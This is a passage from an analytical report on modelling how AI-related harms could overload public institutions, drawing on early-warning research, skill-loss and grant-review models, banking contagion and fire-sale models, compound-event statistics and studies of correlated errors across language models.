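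In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested warning signals on honeybee colonies that survived as well as colonies that collapsed. They examined separately whether the system can have the right kind of transition, whether the available data can reveal the signals, and whether the signals predict collapse. Their models of a colony showed critical slowing down near collapse, but detecting it required longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. In real hives, temperature records showed the expected trends, but these barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature did slightly better, though still not well. An office should likewise check whether its average waiting time gives as much warning as any subtler statistic.

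Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, found no critical slowing down before market crashes in three American and two European stock indices, although they suggest that rising variability could still signal risk. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* reports a different signal, flickering, in which a system switches back and forth between two states before settling in one. Warning signs are hard to find in markets because, as Scheffer and colleagues point out, traders profit from any predictable pattern and so destroy it.

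AI harms may also be hard to predict because critical slowing down appears when pressure rises slowly compared with the speed of recovery, and AI can increase pressure quickly. If a new voice-cloning tool doubled fraud within a week, an office that takes a month to recover from an ordinary bad day could collapse before anything unusual appeared in its records.

### Losing skills to AI

An office's capacity depends partly on its staff's skills, and these may fade if AI does the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two equations. *H* is human capability, from 0 to 1, *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and *K* is the AI's capability relative to a human expert:

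d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do themselves and forget in proportion to what they delegate. Learning builds on existing skill, and the small number *ε* lets people who have lost all their skill start again. In the second equation, delegation tends to grow when the AI is better than the people, and grows faster when many others already delegate.

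Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps. Everyone began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. The decline was steepest near *K* = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. By their benchmark scores, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

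The equations themselves have no threshold at 0.85. For every *K* below 1 they have two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and total delegation. The skilled state becomes unstable only at *K* = 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random fluctuations, which push some simulated people into dependence before *K* reaches 1. The outcome also depends on where people start, so 0.85 cannot be a property of AI alone. In their supplementary analysis, people who start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their tasks stay near full capability for every *K* below 1.

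The claim that dependence is irreversible also follows from the assumptions. In these equations, people who have lost all their skill and delegate everything would continue to do so even if the AI became useless (*K* = 0). They do recover if they lose access to the AI. The paper gives the recovery time as 78 time units in one place, but elsewhere gives about 2,000 for regaining half of full capability. Solving the first equation with the paper's values gives about 92 time units for regaining half, which is less than half the length of the simulation. The larger figure does not seem to account for learning speeding up as skill returns.

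The forgetting rate *β* is the only parameter that comes from studies of people losing particular skills. In one study, students who had used GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17% lower in an exam without it, which gives a rate of 0.047 per session. The other three rates come from doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, drivers who used satellite navigation and pilots who used autopilots. Each rate is calculated from a single measured or inferred decline, so the model is bound to fit that decline. The pilots' rate is also calculated by treating a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill.

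Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from international school tests in 15 countries, using internet adoption in place of *D*. The equation accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.946). But *K* does not appear in that equation, and the fit took delegation as given, so it could not test whether falling skill leads to more delegation, which is the feedback that produces the two stable states. The fit also gave *α* = 0.013 and *β* = 0.004, lower than the simulation's baseline values of 0.05 and 0.03. The researchers say that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which they describe as a hypothesis.

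### AI reviewers and a flood of grant proposals

In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, Ray (2026) models a funding agency that uses AI to deal with overload. Scientists who think funding decisions have become political can refuse to review proposals, submit more of their own, or both. The agency uses AI reviewers to make up for the shortage of reviewers, and the public accepts them, rejects them or goes to court.

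Let *r* be the share of scientists who refuse to review and *p* the share who submit extra proposals. Ray sets the normal workload and the normal number of human reviews to 1, and defines

workload = 1 + *χp*

capacity = 1 − *r* + *β*φ.

Here *χ* is the extra work if everyone submits more, φ is how far the agency deploys AI, and *β* is the review capacity that full deployment would add. (This *β* has nothing to do with forgetting.) In Ray's baseline simulation, nobody ends up refusing to review and everyone submits more, so *r* = 0 and *p* = 1. Capacity then covers the workload only if

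*β*φ ≥ *χ*,

with φ at the highest level the agency can reach. Ray's default values are 0.70 for *β*, 0.85 for that highest level and 1.5 for *χ*. The AI therefore adds 0.595 where the agency needs 1.5, and the workload ends up at 1.57 times capacity.

The rule correctly predicted whether the agency could keep up in 120 of 121 parameter combinations. This confirms that the simulation matches the algebra, but it is not evidence about real agencies. Ray measured none of the three values and presents them as targets for future research. The flood of proposals also depends on assumed rewards. Ray sets the benefit of an extra proposal at 0.20 and the congestion penalty at 0.30 times the excess workload. That penalty is about 0.17 at the end of the baseline run, so submitting more is always worthwhile. At a rate of 0.40, the penalty would be about 0.23, and some scientists would stop submitting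 extra proposals.

If everyone submits more and nobody refuses, the rule describes a threshold without hysteresis. The agency would keep up if *β*φ rose above *χ*, and the overload would return at the same value if *β*φ fell back. The agency could also lower *χ*. Ray reports that the US National Institutes of Health now accepts at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, because AI has made proposals easier to produce.

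Public trust in the agency has two stable states in the model. With all other settings the same, trust recovered fully when 7% of scientists refused to review at the start and collapsed when 20% did. When 45% refused, refusal spread to everyone and the agency also ran short of money for AI. Trust and capacity can also fail separately. When Ray made public acceptance rebuild confidence in AI review about twice as fast, trust recovered completely, but the overload was exactly as bad as before. This matters for any model of response capacity, because an office that clears its backlog with AI may still lose the cooperation of the people it serves. How often trust recovers is much less certain. Trust recovered but capacity did not in 38 of 100 runs in which simulated people copied one another individually, and the range of possible outcomes changed when Ray modelled chance differently.

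### Telling a tipping point from a steep decline

A model that assumes irreversibility cannot provide evidence for it. For instance, *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) derives an exact condition for when harmful conduct spreads through an institution, but assumes that a member who starts to do harm never stops. This assumption is reasonable for studying how harm starts, but it leaves open whether an institution would recover.

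Data from the decline may not show whether there was a tipping point either, because a steep but reversible curve can fit them equally well. A tipping point and a reversible curve differ in what happens when the pressure eases and in whether offices under the same pressure can remain in different states.

| Observation | Steep but reversible decline | Tipping point | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
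| Pressure returns to a level the office used to handle well | Performance returns to its old level | Performance stays poor | The office may still be recovering, or may have lost funding in the meantime |
| Similar offices face the same pressure | They perform about equally well | Some do well and others badly, depending on past overload | The weaker offices may always have had worse management |
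| Brief surges of different sizes hit an office | It recovers from all of them | It recovers from small surges but not from large ones | A large surge may lead to new rules that slow the work |
| Some experienced staff leave | Few others follow | The losses cause further losses until the team is much smaller | A better employer nearby may be attracting them all |

The modeller has to decide in advance how long to wait for a recovery. The fraud office needs four weeks to clear its backlog, so someone who checked after two might conclude that the damage was permanent.

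Staff departures can be a more direct test because they show the feedback itself. If the extra work left by each resignation leads, on average, to more than one other resignation, the team keeps shrinking until something changes. To estimate this average, an analyst could look at resignations with an outside cause, such as a partner's move to another city, and compare the number of colleagues who leave in the following months with the number who leave similar teams.

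Many courts and hospitals have already been through overload and relief, so researchers can study whether they recover without pushing one to collapse. The German hospital study described earlier did not show whether the higher death rate in crowded departments persisted after occupancy fell. Researchers with daily records could compare similar patients in the same department on days at 85% occupancy, some soon after a crowded spell and others after a quiet one. If the death rates were the same, a model of that department would not need a tipping point.

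## Modelling contagion and financial buffers

The models so far each cover a single office, but an institution in trouble can also cause others that rely on it to fail. When failure spreads between institutions through obligations or dependence, economists call it *contagion*. They have studied it closely in banking, where accounts record how much each bank owes and how large a loss it can bear.

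### Losses along a chain of debts

When several banks owe each other money, none of them knows what it can pay until it knows what the others will pay. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved this problem by working out all the payments together. In their model, creditors come before owners, and a bank that cannot pay in full divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes each of them. Bank *i* therefore pays

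*pᵢ* = min(*dᵢ*, *cᵢ* − *xᵢ* + Σ *aⱼᵢpⱼ*).

Here *dᵢ* is everything the bank owes, *cᵢ* is the value of its assets outside the group of banks, and *xᵢ* is its loss on those assets. The sum is what the other banks pay it, where *aⱼᵢ* is the share of bank *j*'s debts owed to bank *i*. To find the payments, an analyst assumes that every bank pays in full, works out what each could then afford to pay, and repeats the calculation with the lower payments until they stop changing.

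Suppose that bank A owes B 10, B owes C 10, and C owes money only to its depositors. Each bank has *capital* of 4, which is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. A then loses 10 on bad loans. Its capital absorbs 4, so it pays B 6 less than it owes. B's capital absorbs 4 of that, so it pays C 2 less than it owes. C survives with 2 of its capital left. If each bank had started with capital of only 2, all three would have failed.

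| Case | A loses | B loses | C loses | C's depositors lose | Banks that fail | Final loss to owners and depositors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of 4 each | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | A and B | 10 |
| Capital of 2 each | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | All three | 10 |
| Capital of 4 each, with failure costs | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 5.25 | All three | 17.25 |

In the first two cases, owners and depositors together lose the 10 that A lost at the start. Adding up the losses of A, B and C would count some of the money more than once. The chain of debts determines who bears the loss and how many banks fail, but does not make the loss bigger.

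The last case adds a cost of failure, such as legal fees and delayed payments. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) models this cost as a fixed proportion of whatever a failing bank cannot pay. If the proportion is one half, A's shortfall of 6 becomes 9, B's shortfall of 5 becomes 7.5, and C fails although it had enough capital to survive the original loss. Losses can also grow if banks sell assets in a hurry or if lenders panic.

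### How far direct contagion can reach

A failing bank can do only limited damage to other banks through its debts. Let *w* be its capital, λ*w* its assets outside the banking network, and β the share of its debts that it owes to other financial institutions. If it lost all its outside assets, its owners would lose *w* and its creditors *w*(λ − 1). Other financial institutions would bear a share β of the creditors' loss, or β*w*(λ − 1). A group of them could all fail as a result only if their combined capital were no larger than this amount.

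Glasserman and Young estimated these quantities for the 50 largest banks in a 2011 European stress test. On average, β was 14.9%, λ was 24.9 and β(λ − 1) was 3.2. So even a total loss at a typical bank could not make a group of banks fail if their combined capital was more than 3.2 times its own, unless something other than unpaid debts also contributed.

They also compared the chance of contagion with the chance that the same banks would fail from their own losses. In one invented example, a bank at the centre of the network owes 10 to each of four smaller banks, each with capital of 5. The bank at the centre has outside assets of 150 and total debts of 140, and must lose more than 80 before the others fail. If every loss from zero to all of its outside assets is equally likely, the chance of contagion is 47%. The chance that all five banks fail from separate losses of their own is 61%.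 Failure costs of one half raise the chance of contagion to at least 62%. Real banks rarely lose half their assets, so these percentages are useful only for comparison.

In the European data, Glasserman and Young found that connections between banks added at most 1.75% to expected losses, assuming that each bank had at most a 1% chance of failing from its own losses. Failure costs of one half raised this limit to 4.2%. Both figures are averages over good years and bad ones, and they are small because failures are rare, so they are a poor guide to how bad a crisis would be. By the same calculation, each euro that a failing bank could not pay might lead to as much as €1.75 in write-downs across the network, counting each write-down along the chain.

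The result also depends on which creditors a failing bank pays first. Glasserman and Young treat a bank's outside creditors and its fellow banks equally, so outsiders absorb part of every shortfall. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, instead put outside creditors such as depositors first, so other banks take the first losses. They argue that Glasserman and Young's model limits how far contagion can spread because it has no such senior claims. Glasserman and Young reply that ranking creditors by type is difficult because, in practice, both banks and outsiders hold bank debt.

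### Networks that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Acemoglu and colleagues studied whether more connections make a group of banks safer. In their model, each of *n* equally large banks normally has an amount *s* left after paying its outside creditors. One bank then suffers a loss too large to bear. If the loss is less than *ns*, the group's total spare money, the safest arrangement is for every bank to owe every other bank the same amount, because each then bears only a small part of the loss. The most dangerous is a ring, in which each bank owes all its interbank debt to one neighbour.

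When the loss exceeds *ns*, the fully connected network becomes as dangerous as the ring, because the group cannot absorb the loss and every bank is exposed to it. A network with weak links between clusters does better because outside creditors of the cluster that is hit bear more of the loss. Suppose ten banks each have 4 to spare and owe each other large sums. The table compares one fully connected network with two separate groups of five.

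| Loss at one bank | Failures in one network of ten | Failures in two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |

The number of failures matters in this model because a bank that runs short of money has to abandon projects before they pay off. The value lost this way goes to no creditor, so the network can increase the total loss as well as redistribute it.

A group that has survived many losses of 30 might therefore look safe until it faces a loss of 50. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) likewise found that contagion may be very unlikely but extremely widespread when it happens, and that surviving past large shocks is an unreliable guide to the future.

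### Fire sales and lost confidence

Banks can also harm each other without owing each other anything. *Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2014) models *fire sales*, in which banks sell assets quickly and drive down the prices of similar assets that other banks hold. It assumes that each bank wants to keep a fixed ratio of debt to capital. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, debt of 90 and capital of 10, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it loses 2, its capital falls to 8, and it has to sell assets worth 18 to repay debt and restore the ratio. If the sale lowers the price by 1%, a second bank that holds 50 of the same assets loses 0.5. With the same target ratio, it has to sell 4.5, which lowers the price further.

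Greenwood and colleagues applied the model to 90 European banks during the sovereign debt crisis of 2011. They imagined that the government bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain lost half their value. This would have cost the banks €381 billion directly, or 40.1% of their combined capital. The first round of fire sales would then have cost another 245% of their capital, about six times as much.

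The second figure depends on the assumption that selling €10 billion of any asset lowers its price by 0.1%. The extra loss is proportional to this effect, so if prices had fallen a tenth as much, the extra loss would have been 24.5% of capital, less than the direct loss. Greenwood and colleagues note that some assets are harder to sell than they assumed, which would increase the loss, but that banks may start with the assets that are easiest to sell, which would reduce it. When they compared the model with stock prices, vulnerability to other banks' sales explained only 9% of the differences in returns among 49 listed banks from the start of 2010 to July 2011.

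The model separates a bank's vulnerability from the danger it poses to others. A small, heavily indebted bank may be easy to ruin, but its sales would hardly move prices. Injecting modest amounts of capital into the banks whose sales did the most harm could cut the banks' losses from fire sales by more than half. In the model, merging the 20 most exposed banks with the six that held none of the troubled bonds raised losses by 20% of the banking sector's capital, because the merged bank would also sell assets that the safer banks would have kept.

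Falling confidence can spread losses even before anyone defaults or sells. If a borrower looks less likely to repay, its debt loses market value, and lenders that value their assets at market prices have to record a loss. In the crisis of 2007–2009, about two-thirds of the losses from the risk that the other party to a financial contract wouldn't pay came from such falls in value, and only a third from defaults, according to an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. Glasserman and Young cite this estimate and conclude that lost confidence is probably a much more important form of contagion than a simple chain of defaults.

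### Measuring a shortfall and holding a buffer

SRISK, a measure that academics calculate from public data, estimates how much capital financial firms would lack in a crisis. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, compare the calculation to the stress tests that regulators run. For a firm with debt *D* and a stock market value of *W*,

SRISK = *kD* − (1 − *k*)(1 − *m*)*W*,

where *k* is the share of assets the firm should hold as capital and *m* is the share of its stock market value that it would be expected to lose in a crash. Suppose a bank has debt of 900 and a market value of 100, would lose half that value, and should hold 8%. Its SRISK is 72 − 46 = 26. After the crash it would have capital of 50 and assets of 950, and 8% of 950 is 76, so it would indeed be 26 short.

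Brownlees and Engle calculate a country's total by adding up the shortfalls and ignoring any surpluses. If a second bank had 26 to spare, the total shortfall would still be 26, because in a crisis spare capital is hard to move to the firms that need it. Their paper assumed a market fall of more than 10% in a month. V-Lab's *Systemic Risk Welcome Page*, a guide to New York University's weekly estimates, now uses a fall of 40% over six months.

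Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK ranked Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and three other troubled firms among the largest contributors to systemic risk as early as the start of 2005. Firms with higher SRISK before the 2008 crisis also tended to receive more capital from the Federal Reserve during it. But Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) criticise SRISK for relying on stock prices with little checking against firms' accounts. A Federal Reserve staff note (2020) found that it generally understates the capital shortfall because of how it defines one.

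For 23 developed economies, V-Lab also estimates "SRISK capacity", the total shortfall at which the probability of a crisis reaches 50%. Its estimated probability of an American crisis rose from under 2% in mid-2007 to over 75% by September 2008. The calculation relies on past crises, probably including that one, so the rise is weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand would be.

Regulators base a bank's capital requirement partly on the risk of its assets, giving riskier assets a higher weight. These weights can be wrong. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives the example of mortgage-backed securities, whose losses in the financial crisis were unexpectedly large. Regulators therefore also use a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk. Similarly, an office that estimates its workload in hours could also count its cases, because AI-written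 reports may take longer to handle than the old timings it relies on.

Many regulators also have a *countercyclical capital buffer*, an extra requirement that they raise when lending grows fast and lower in a crisis. The Bank of England cut Britain's from 1% to zero in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000, all with full risk weight, and capital of 100. It must hold capital equal to 8% of its assets, plus a buffer of 2%. After losing 15, it has 85 in capital and 985 in assets. To get back to 10% by selling assets, it would have to sell 135. If the regulator drops the buffer, the bank needs only 78.8 in capital and does not have to sell anything.

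This works only if banks are willing to let their capital ratios fall. Greenwood and colleagues cite Adrian and Shin (2010), who found that commercial banks adjust their assets to keep leverage steady after gains and losses. A bank that behaved this way would sell assets even after the regulator had relaxed the rule. But the research predates the modern countercyclical buffer, so it is only indirect evidence about what banks do when a regulator releases one. A bank might also hold on to its capital because it expects the requirement to rise again, or because its lenders would see a lower ratio as a sign of weakness.

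### AI inside the financial system

Banking models fit AI harms best within finance, where institutions already record their debts, capital and holdings. Direct losses from AI-enabled fraud are currently too small to be likely to make large banks fail. Victims reported $893 million of AI-related losses to the FBI for 2025, less than a thousandth of the roughly €950 billion in capital that the 90 European banks had in 2011. The victims, rather than banks, presumably bore much of these losses.

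AI could make fire sales more damaging. Hacker and colleagues warn that institutions whose AI models were trained on similar data could herd, making markets more volatile in times of stress. An analyst could represent this in the fire-sale model by having banks hold more of the same assets or sell them at the same time.

However, that model would not capture the danger of faster trading. When Greenwood and colleagues let banks sell gradually over several rounds, total sales and losses stayed about the same. A real market might absorb sales spread over a month but not the same sales in an hour, because buyers need time to raise money. To study fast AI trading, a modeller would have to make the fall in price depend on the speed of the sales as well as their size.

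AI could also damage confidence. A faked video of a bank's chief executive admitting to hidden losses might lower the value of the bank's debt before anyone had checked the video. Other banks holding that debt would record a loss, even if the first bank was sound. They would recover the loss once the video was shown to be fake, unless they had already sold the debt or failed.

Banks that share an AI supplier can also fail to pay on time even when they have plenty of assets. This could happen if two banks use the same service to check payments for fraud and it stops working for a day. A clearing model based only on the value of their assets would show no loss. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues is closer to this case, because in that model a bank that lacks money when its debts fall due has to abandon projects early. A central bank can prevent this by acting as a *lender of last resort*,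 lending to sound institutions that are temporarily short of money.

### Borrowing the models for other AI harms

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies outside finance. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that the collapse of a whole financial system has a structure of interactions that probably occurs in no other domain. But in one of their scenarios, AI agents trade power on an electricity grid and may herd, so some of the tools for markets might be useful there. Hacker and colleagues borrow the concept of systemic risk from finance but warn that AI systems are more opaque than financial markets, which have fairly well-defined capital and rules.

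Public services depend on each other much as banks do. A court may rely on a cloud provider, which relies on a software supplier. But a loss can grow or shrink at each link between services, even without a panic or fire sale. The rule that debts pass losses on without enlarging them comes from accounting, where a bank that receives 6 less is 6 poorer. Suppose a court pays £1,000 a day for a login service and £50,000 a day for its staff. If the login service fails and nobody can work, the court loses fifty times what the service costs. If staff can switch to paper, it may lose very little. The modeller therefore has to find out how much work each institution can still do without the service it relies on.

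Staff time also differs from capital because it cannot be stored. An office can build a buffer by training people in quiet periods, but it cannot save their unused hours for a surge. A queue is therefore a better model of staff time, while financial buffers are a closer match for emergency funds or spare equipment. Public trust can build up and run down like capital, but it has no agreed unit, so an analyst cannot add a loss of trust to a shortage of staff or offset one against the other.

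Public services have no equivalent of a lender of last resort. A central bank can create money in a day, but training a fraud investigator takes longer. The nearest substitute is help from other agencies, such as the staff who volunteer to back up FEMA, but those agencies may be short-staffed too.

As with the densely connected banks, sharing helps police forces that lend each other officers as long as the group has enough spare capacity for the surge. When the surge exceeds that capacity, dense connections may be less dangerous for police forces than for banks, because a force can usually refuse to send officers it needs at home, whereas a bank cannot refuse a loss when its borrower fails. The danger would be greater if an agreement obliged forces to help whatever their own situation.

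The fire-sale model fits the idea that AI harms use up a shared capacity better, because it does not require one institution to owe another anything. If five police forces try to hire the same few computer-forensics contractors in one week, the contractors' pay goes up and each force gets fewer of them than it planned for. The contractors correspond to the buyers with limited money, and the rise in their pay corresponds to the fall in asset prices. An analyst would have to measure how quickly pay goes up and how many more contractors the higher pay attracts, since the size of the effect depends on this, just as the European estimate depended on the assumed fall in prices.

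The easiest part of SRISK to borrow is its rule for totals, which adds up shortfalls without subtracting surpluses. Suppose that a surge in AI-enabled crime leaves a fraud centre 60 staff hours short each day and a cyber unit 30 hours short, while a court has 50 hours to spare. The combined shortage is 90 hours. Subtracting the court's spare hours would give 40, which would be right only if court staff could investigate fraud and computer break-ins.

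## Estimating whether shocks arrive together

When a surge in AI-enabled crime leaves a fraud centre and a cyber unit short of staff on the same day, neither can help the other. How often this happens depends partly on why surges coincide. Some coincide by chance. If ten harms are independent and each has a 5% chance of occurring in a given year, two or more will occur in the same year about once every twelve years. Harms can also have a common cause, as when a new AI model helps both scammers and intruders. One harm can also cause another, as when intruders steal customer records that scammers then use. A cluster of technology outages, like the one in November 2026, could have any of these explanations.

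What would help depends on why the harms coincide. Stopping the break-ins would prevent fraud that relies on stolen records, but not fraud that only shares a cause with the break-ins. If the harms coincide by chance, removing one has no effect on the other, and the office needs only enough spare staff for the occasional bad week.

An analyst can start by comparing how often two harms surge together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If fraud and break-ins each surge in 10% of weeks, they would surge together by chance in about 1% of weeks, or once every two years. If they surge together much more often, they probably have a common cause or affect each other. If a new model is the only link, the excess should disappear when the analyst compares only weeks when the same models were available. If break-ins cause fraud, the excess should remain, and many fraud victims should be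 people whose records the intruders took.

### Ten harms and one bad year in ten

Suppose now that the ten harms share a cause. One year in ten is bad, perhaps because a powerful new model has come out, and each harm then has a 32% chance of striking. In other years the chance is 2%. Each harm still strikes in 5% of years overall, because 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. Within each kind of year, the harms are independent.

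If each of ten independent harms has a chance *p* of striking, the probability that none strikes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, that exactly one does is 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹, and that exactly two do is 45*p*²(1 − *p*)⁸. Subtracting all three from 1 gives the chance of three or more. That chance is 1.2% when *p* is 5%. It is 66.9% at the bad-year value of *p* and 0.09% at the ordinary-year value. If one year in ten is bad, the overall chance is 0.1 × 66.9% + 0.9 × 0.09%, or 6.8%.

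| Harms in one year | If independent | With one bad year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 73.7% |
| One or two | 39.0% | 19.5% |
| Three or more | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Five or more (included above) | 0.006% | 1.9% |

The average is half a harm a year whether or not the risks are correlated, because expected values add up either way. But with correlated risks, an office that can cope with two harms a year would be overwhelmed about once every 15 years instead of once every 87. It would also have more years with no harm, which could make its spare staff look like waste.

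### What correlation leaves out

The correlation coefficient is the usual measure of how closely two quantities move together. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for independent quantities. In the example with bad years, the correlation between any two harms is 0.17, which many analysts would call weak. Years with three or more harms are still almost six times as common as they would be without that correlation.

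Correlation also doesn't determine how many harms strike together. Suppose instead that some event sets off all ten harms in 0.89% of years, and that each has a 4.15% chance in every other year. Each harm still strikes in 5% of years, with a correlation of 0.17 between any two. Three or more now strike in only 1.6% of years, but all ten strike together about once in 110 years, compared with less than once in 800,000 years in the earlier version. An analyst who knew only the averages and the correlations could not tell which situation to prepare for.

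Harms that vary in size, such as the money lost to fraud, raise the same problem. According to *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, correlation is an adequate measure only for events of moderate size and for a family of distributions that includes the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For extremes, statisticians use *tail dependence*. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, define it for two quantities *X* and *Y* as

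λ = lim P(*X* is above its *t*-quantile, given that *Y* is above its *t*-quantile), as *t* approaches 1.

The *t*-quantile is the level that a quantity stays below with probability *t*. If *t* is 0.99 and the data are yearly, the expression gives the chance that fraud has a once-in-a-century year when break-ins have one. The coefficient λ is the value this chance approaches as *t* approaches 1.

The table compares a normal distribution and a *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often. Both have a correlation of 0.5.

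| How rare the year is for break-ins | Chance that it is as rare for fraud (normal) | Chance that it is as rare for fraud (*t*-distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 24% | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
| In the limit (λ) | 0% | 25% |

*Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) points out that λ is zero for normal variables at any correlation below 1. So an analyst who assumes normal distributions in effect assumes that the worst years for fraud and for break-ins almost never coincide. The *t*-distribution differs because it multiplies two normal variables by the same random number. When that number is large, both harms can become extreme, as in the bad years of the earlier example.

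Typhoons show how much dependence between shocks can matter. *Assessing the Risks of Typhoon-Induced Multi-Hazards in South Korea* (2025) examined storm surge, wind and rain at several places on the coast. If the three were independent, all of them would exceed their once-in-ten-years levels together about once in 1,000 years. The actual interval was at most 30 years at Wando and 116 years at Busan, so dependence can differ a great deal even between two ports in one country.

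### Four kinds of compound event

*A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020) gives a useful checklist of four ways in which events can combine, though some events fit more than one type. The climate examples in the table come from the same researchers' slides, *A typology of compound climate and weather events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020), and the AI examples are invented.

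| Type | Climate example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned: an existing condition makes a hazard worse | Heavy rain falls on snow and causes a flood | A voice-cloning tool spreads while a fraud office already has a long backlog |
| Simultaneous ("multivariate" in the typology) | Drought and heat ruin crops | Fraud and break-ins surge in the same week |
| Successive | Several hurricanes form within days of each other | A second fraud surge begins before staff have cleared the first |
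| Spread over several places | El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, damages maize harvests on several continents | Every police force has a surge at once, so none can lend officers |

Looking only for harms that surge in the same week would miss much of this. For successive surges, the period to search depends on how long recovery takes. If a fraud centre needs four weeks to clear a backlog, a surge in break-ins three weeks after a surge in fraud still competes for the same staff. An analyst needs records from several forces to detect the last type, because each force's own records would show only one ordinary surge.

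Researchers have studied simultaneous events more than the other three types. *The growth in compound weather and climate event research* (Brett, White and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 366 papers from 2012 to 2022 covering 388 compound events. Of these events, 72% were simultaneous, 12% successive, 4% spread over several places and 3% preconditioned, and most of the rest combined types. Because these percentages reflect what researchers chose to study, they do not show how often each type occurs.

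Brett and colleagues also explain why the current definition of a compound event includes independent events. An earlier definition required statistical dependence, which would have excluded two storms with unrelated causes that hit the same place in succession, even though such storms can do more damage together than apart. Similarly, two unrelated surges can overwhelm a fraud office, so a model should include shocks that coincide by chance.

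### Counting national crises since 1970

Delannoy and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on whether different kinds of crisis have come to coincide more often. They combined six datasets covering 175 countries from 1970 to 2019 and sorted shocks into six categories: climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict. For each country and year, they listed the types of shock that occurred and counted every pair. A country with a flood, a currency crisis and a terrorist attack in one year had three pairs.

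The number of pairs rose worldwide from 1970 to 2000. It rose fastest in Asia, where it reached nearly 1.75% of the number there would be if every country had every type of shock in the same year. Other regions peaked between 0.5% and 1%. After 2000 the number fell everywhere except in the Middle East and Africa, where it levelled off. Delannoy and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the common assumption that shocks increasingly coincide.

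Changes in reporting make both the rise and the fall hard to interpret. Disaster records became more complete over time, which may explain part of the rise. The researchers think more systematic reporting after 2000 could also explain the later trend. Their food production data end in 2013, which would lower the count in the last years even if nothing had changed. Richer countries also report disasters more fully than poorer ones.

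A larger problem for detecting clustering is that the number of pairs grows faster than the number of shocks. Four types of shock in one year make six pairs, and eight make 28. The count would therefore rise steeply if unrelated shocks became more common. The three most frequent pairs all include terrorist attacks, which are also the most frequent shock in the data. To separate clustering from frequency, an analyst could repeatedly move each type of shock to random years within the same country and decade, recount the pairs each time, and check whether the real count is unusually high.

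The study is also too coarse for estimating overload. It leaves out severity because the datasets measured it inconsistently, so a minor flood counts as much as a catastrophic one. It groups shocks by calendar year, so it pairs a shock in January with one the following December, but not a shock in December with one the following January. Its technological shocks are events such as explosions, oil spills and plane crashes, with no category for cyberattacks or AI. Analysts could adapt its method to AI harms, but it doesn't estimate how often those harms coincide.

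### Mistakes that AI models share

If many institutions use AI models that fail on the same cases, one weakness can cause harm in all of them at once. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make similar mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

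Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and, where they knew it, design. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be more alike. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

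Other tests have found similar patterns. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. All 37 failed the same 160 questions, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Some of these failures could be due to errors in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

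Two models could make the same mistake whenever both are wrong, yet rarely be wrong on the same question, so agreement between wrong answers does not show how often models fail together. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so all of them failed on the other 1.6%. If the models had failed independently, and each had been wrong even 30% of the time, all 15 would have failed on fewer than one question in ten million.

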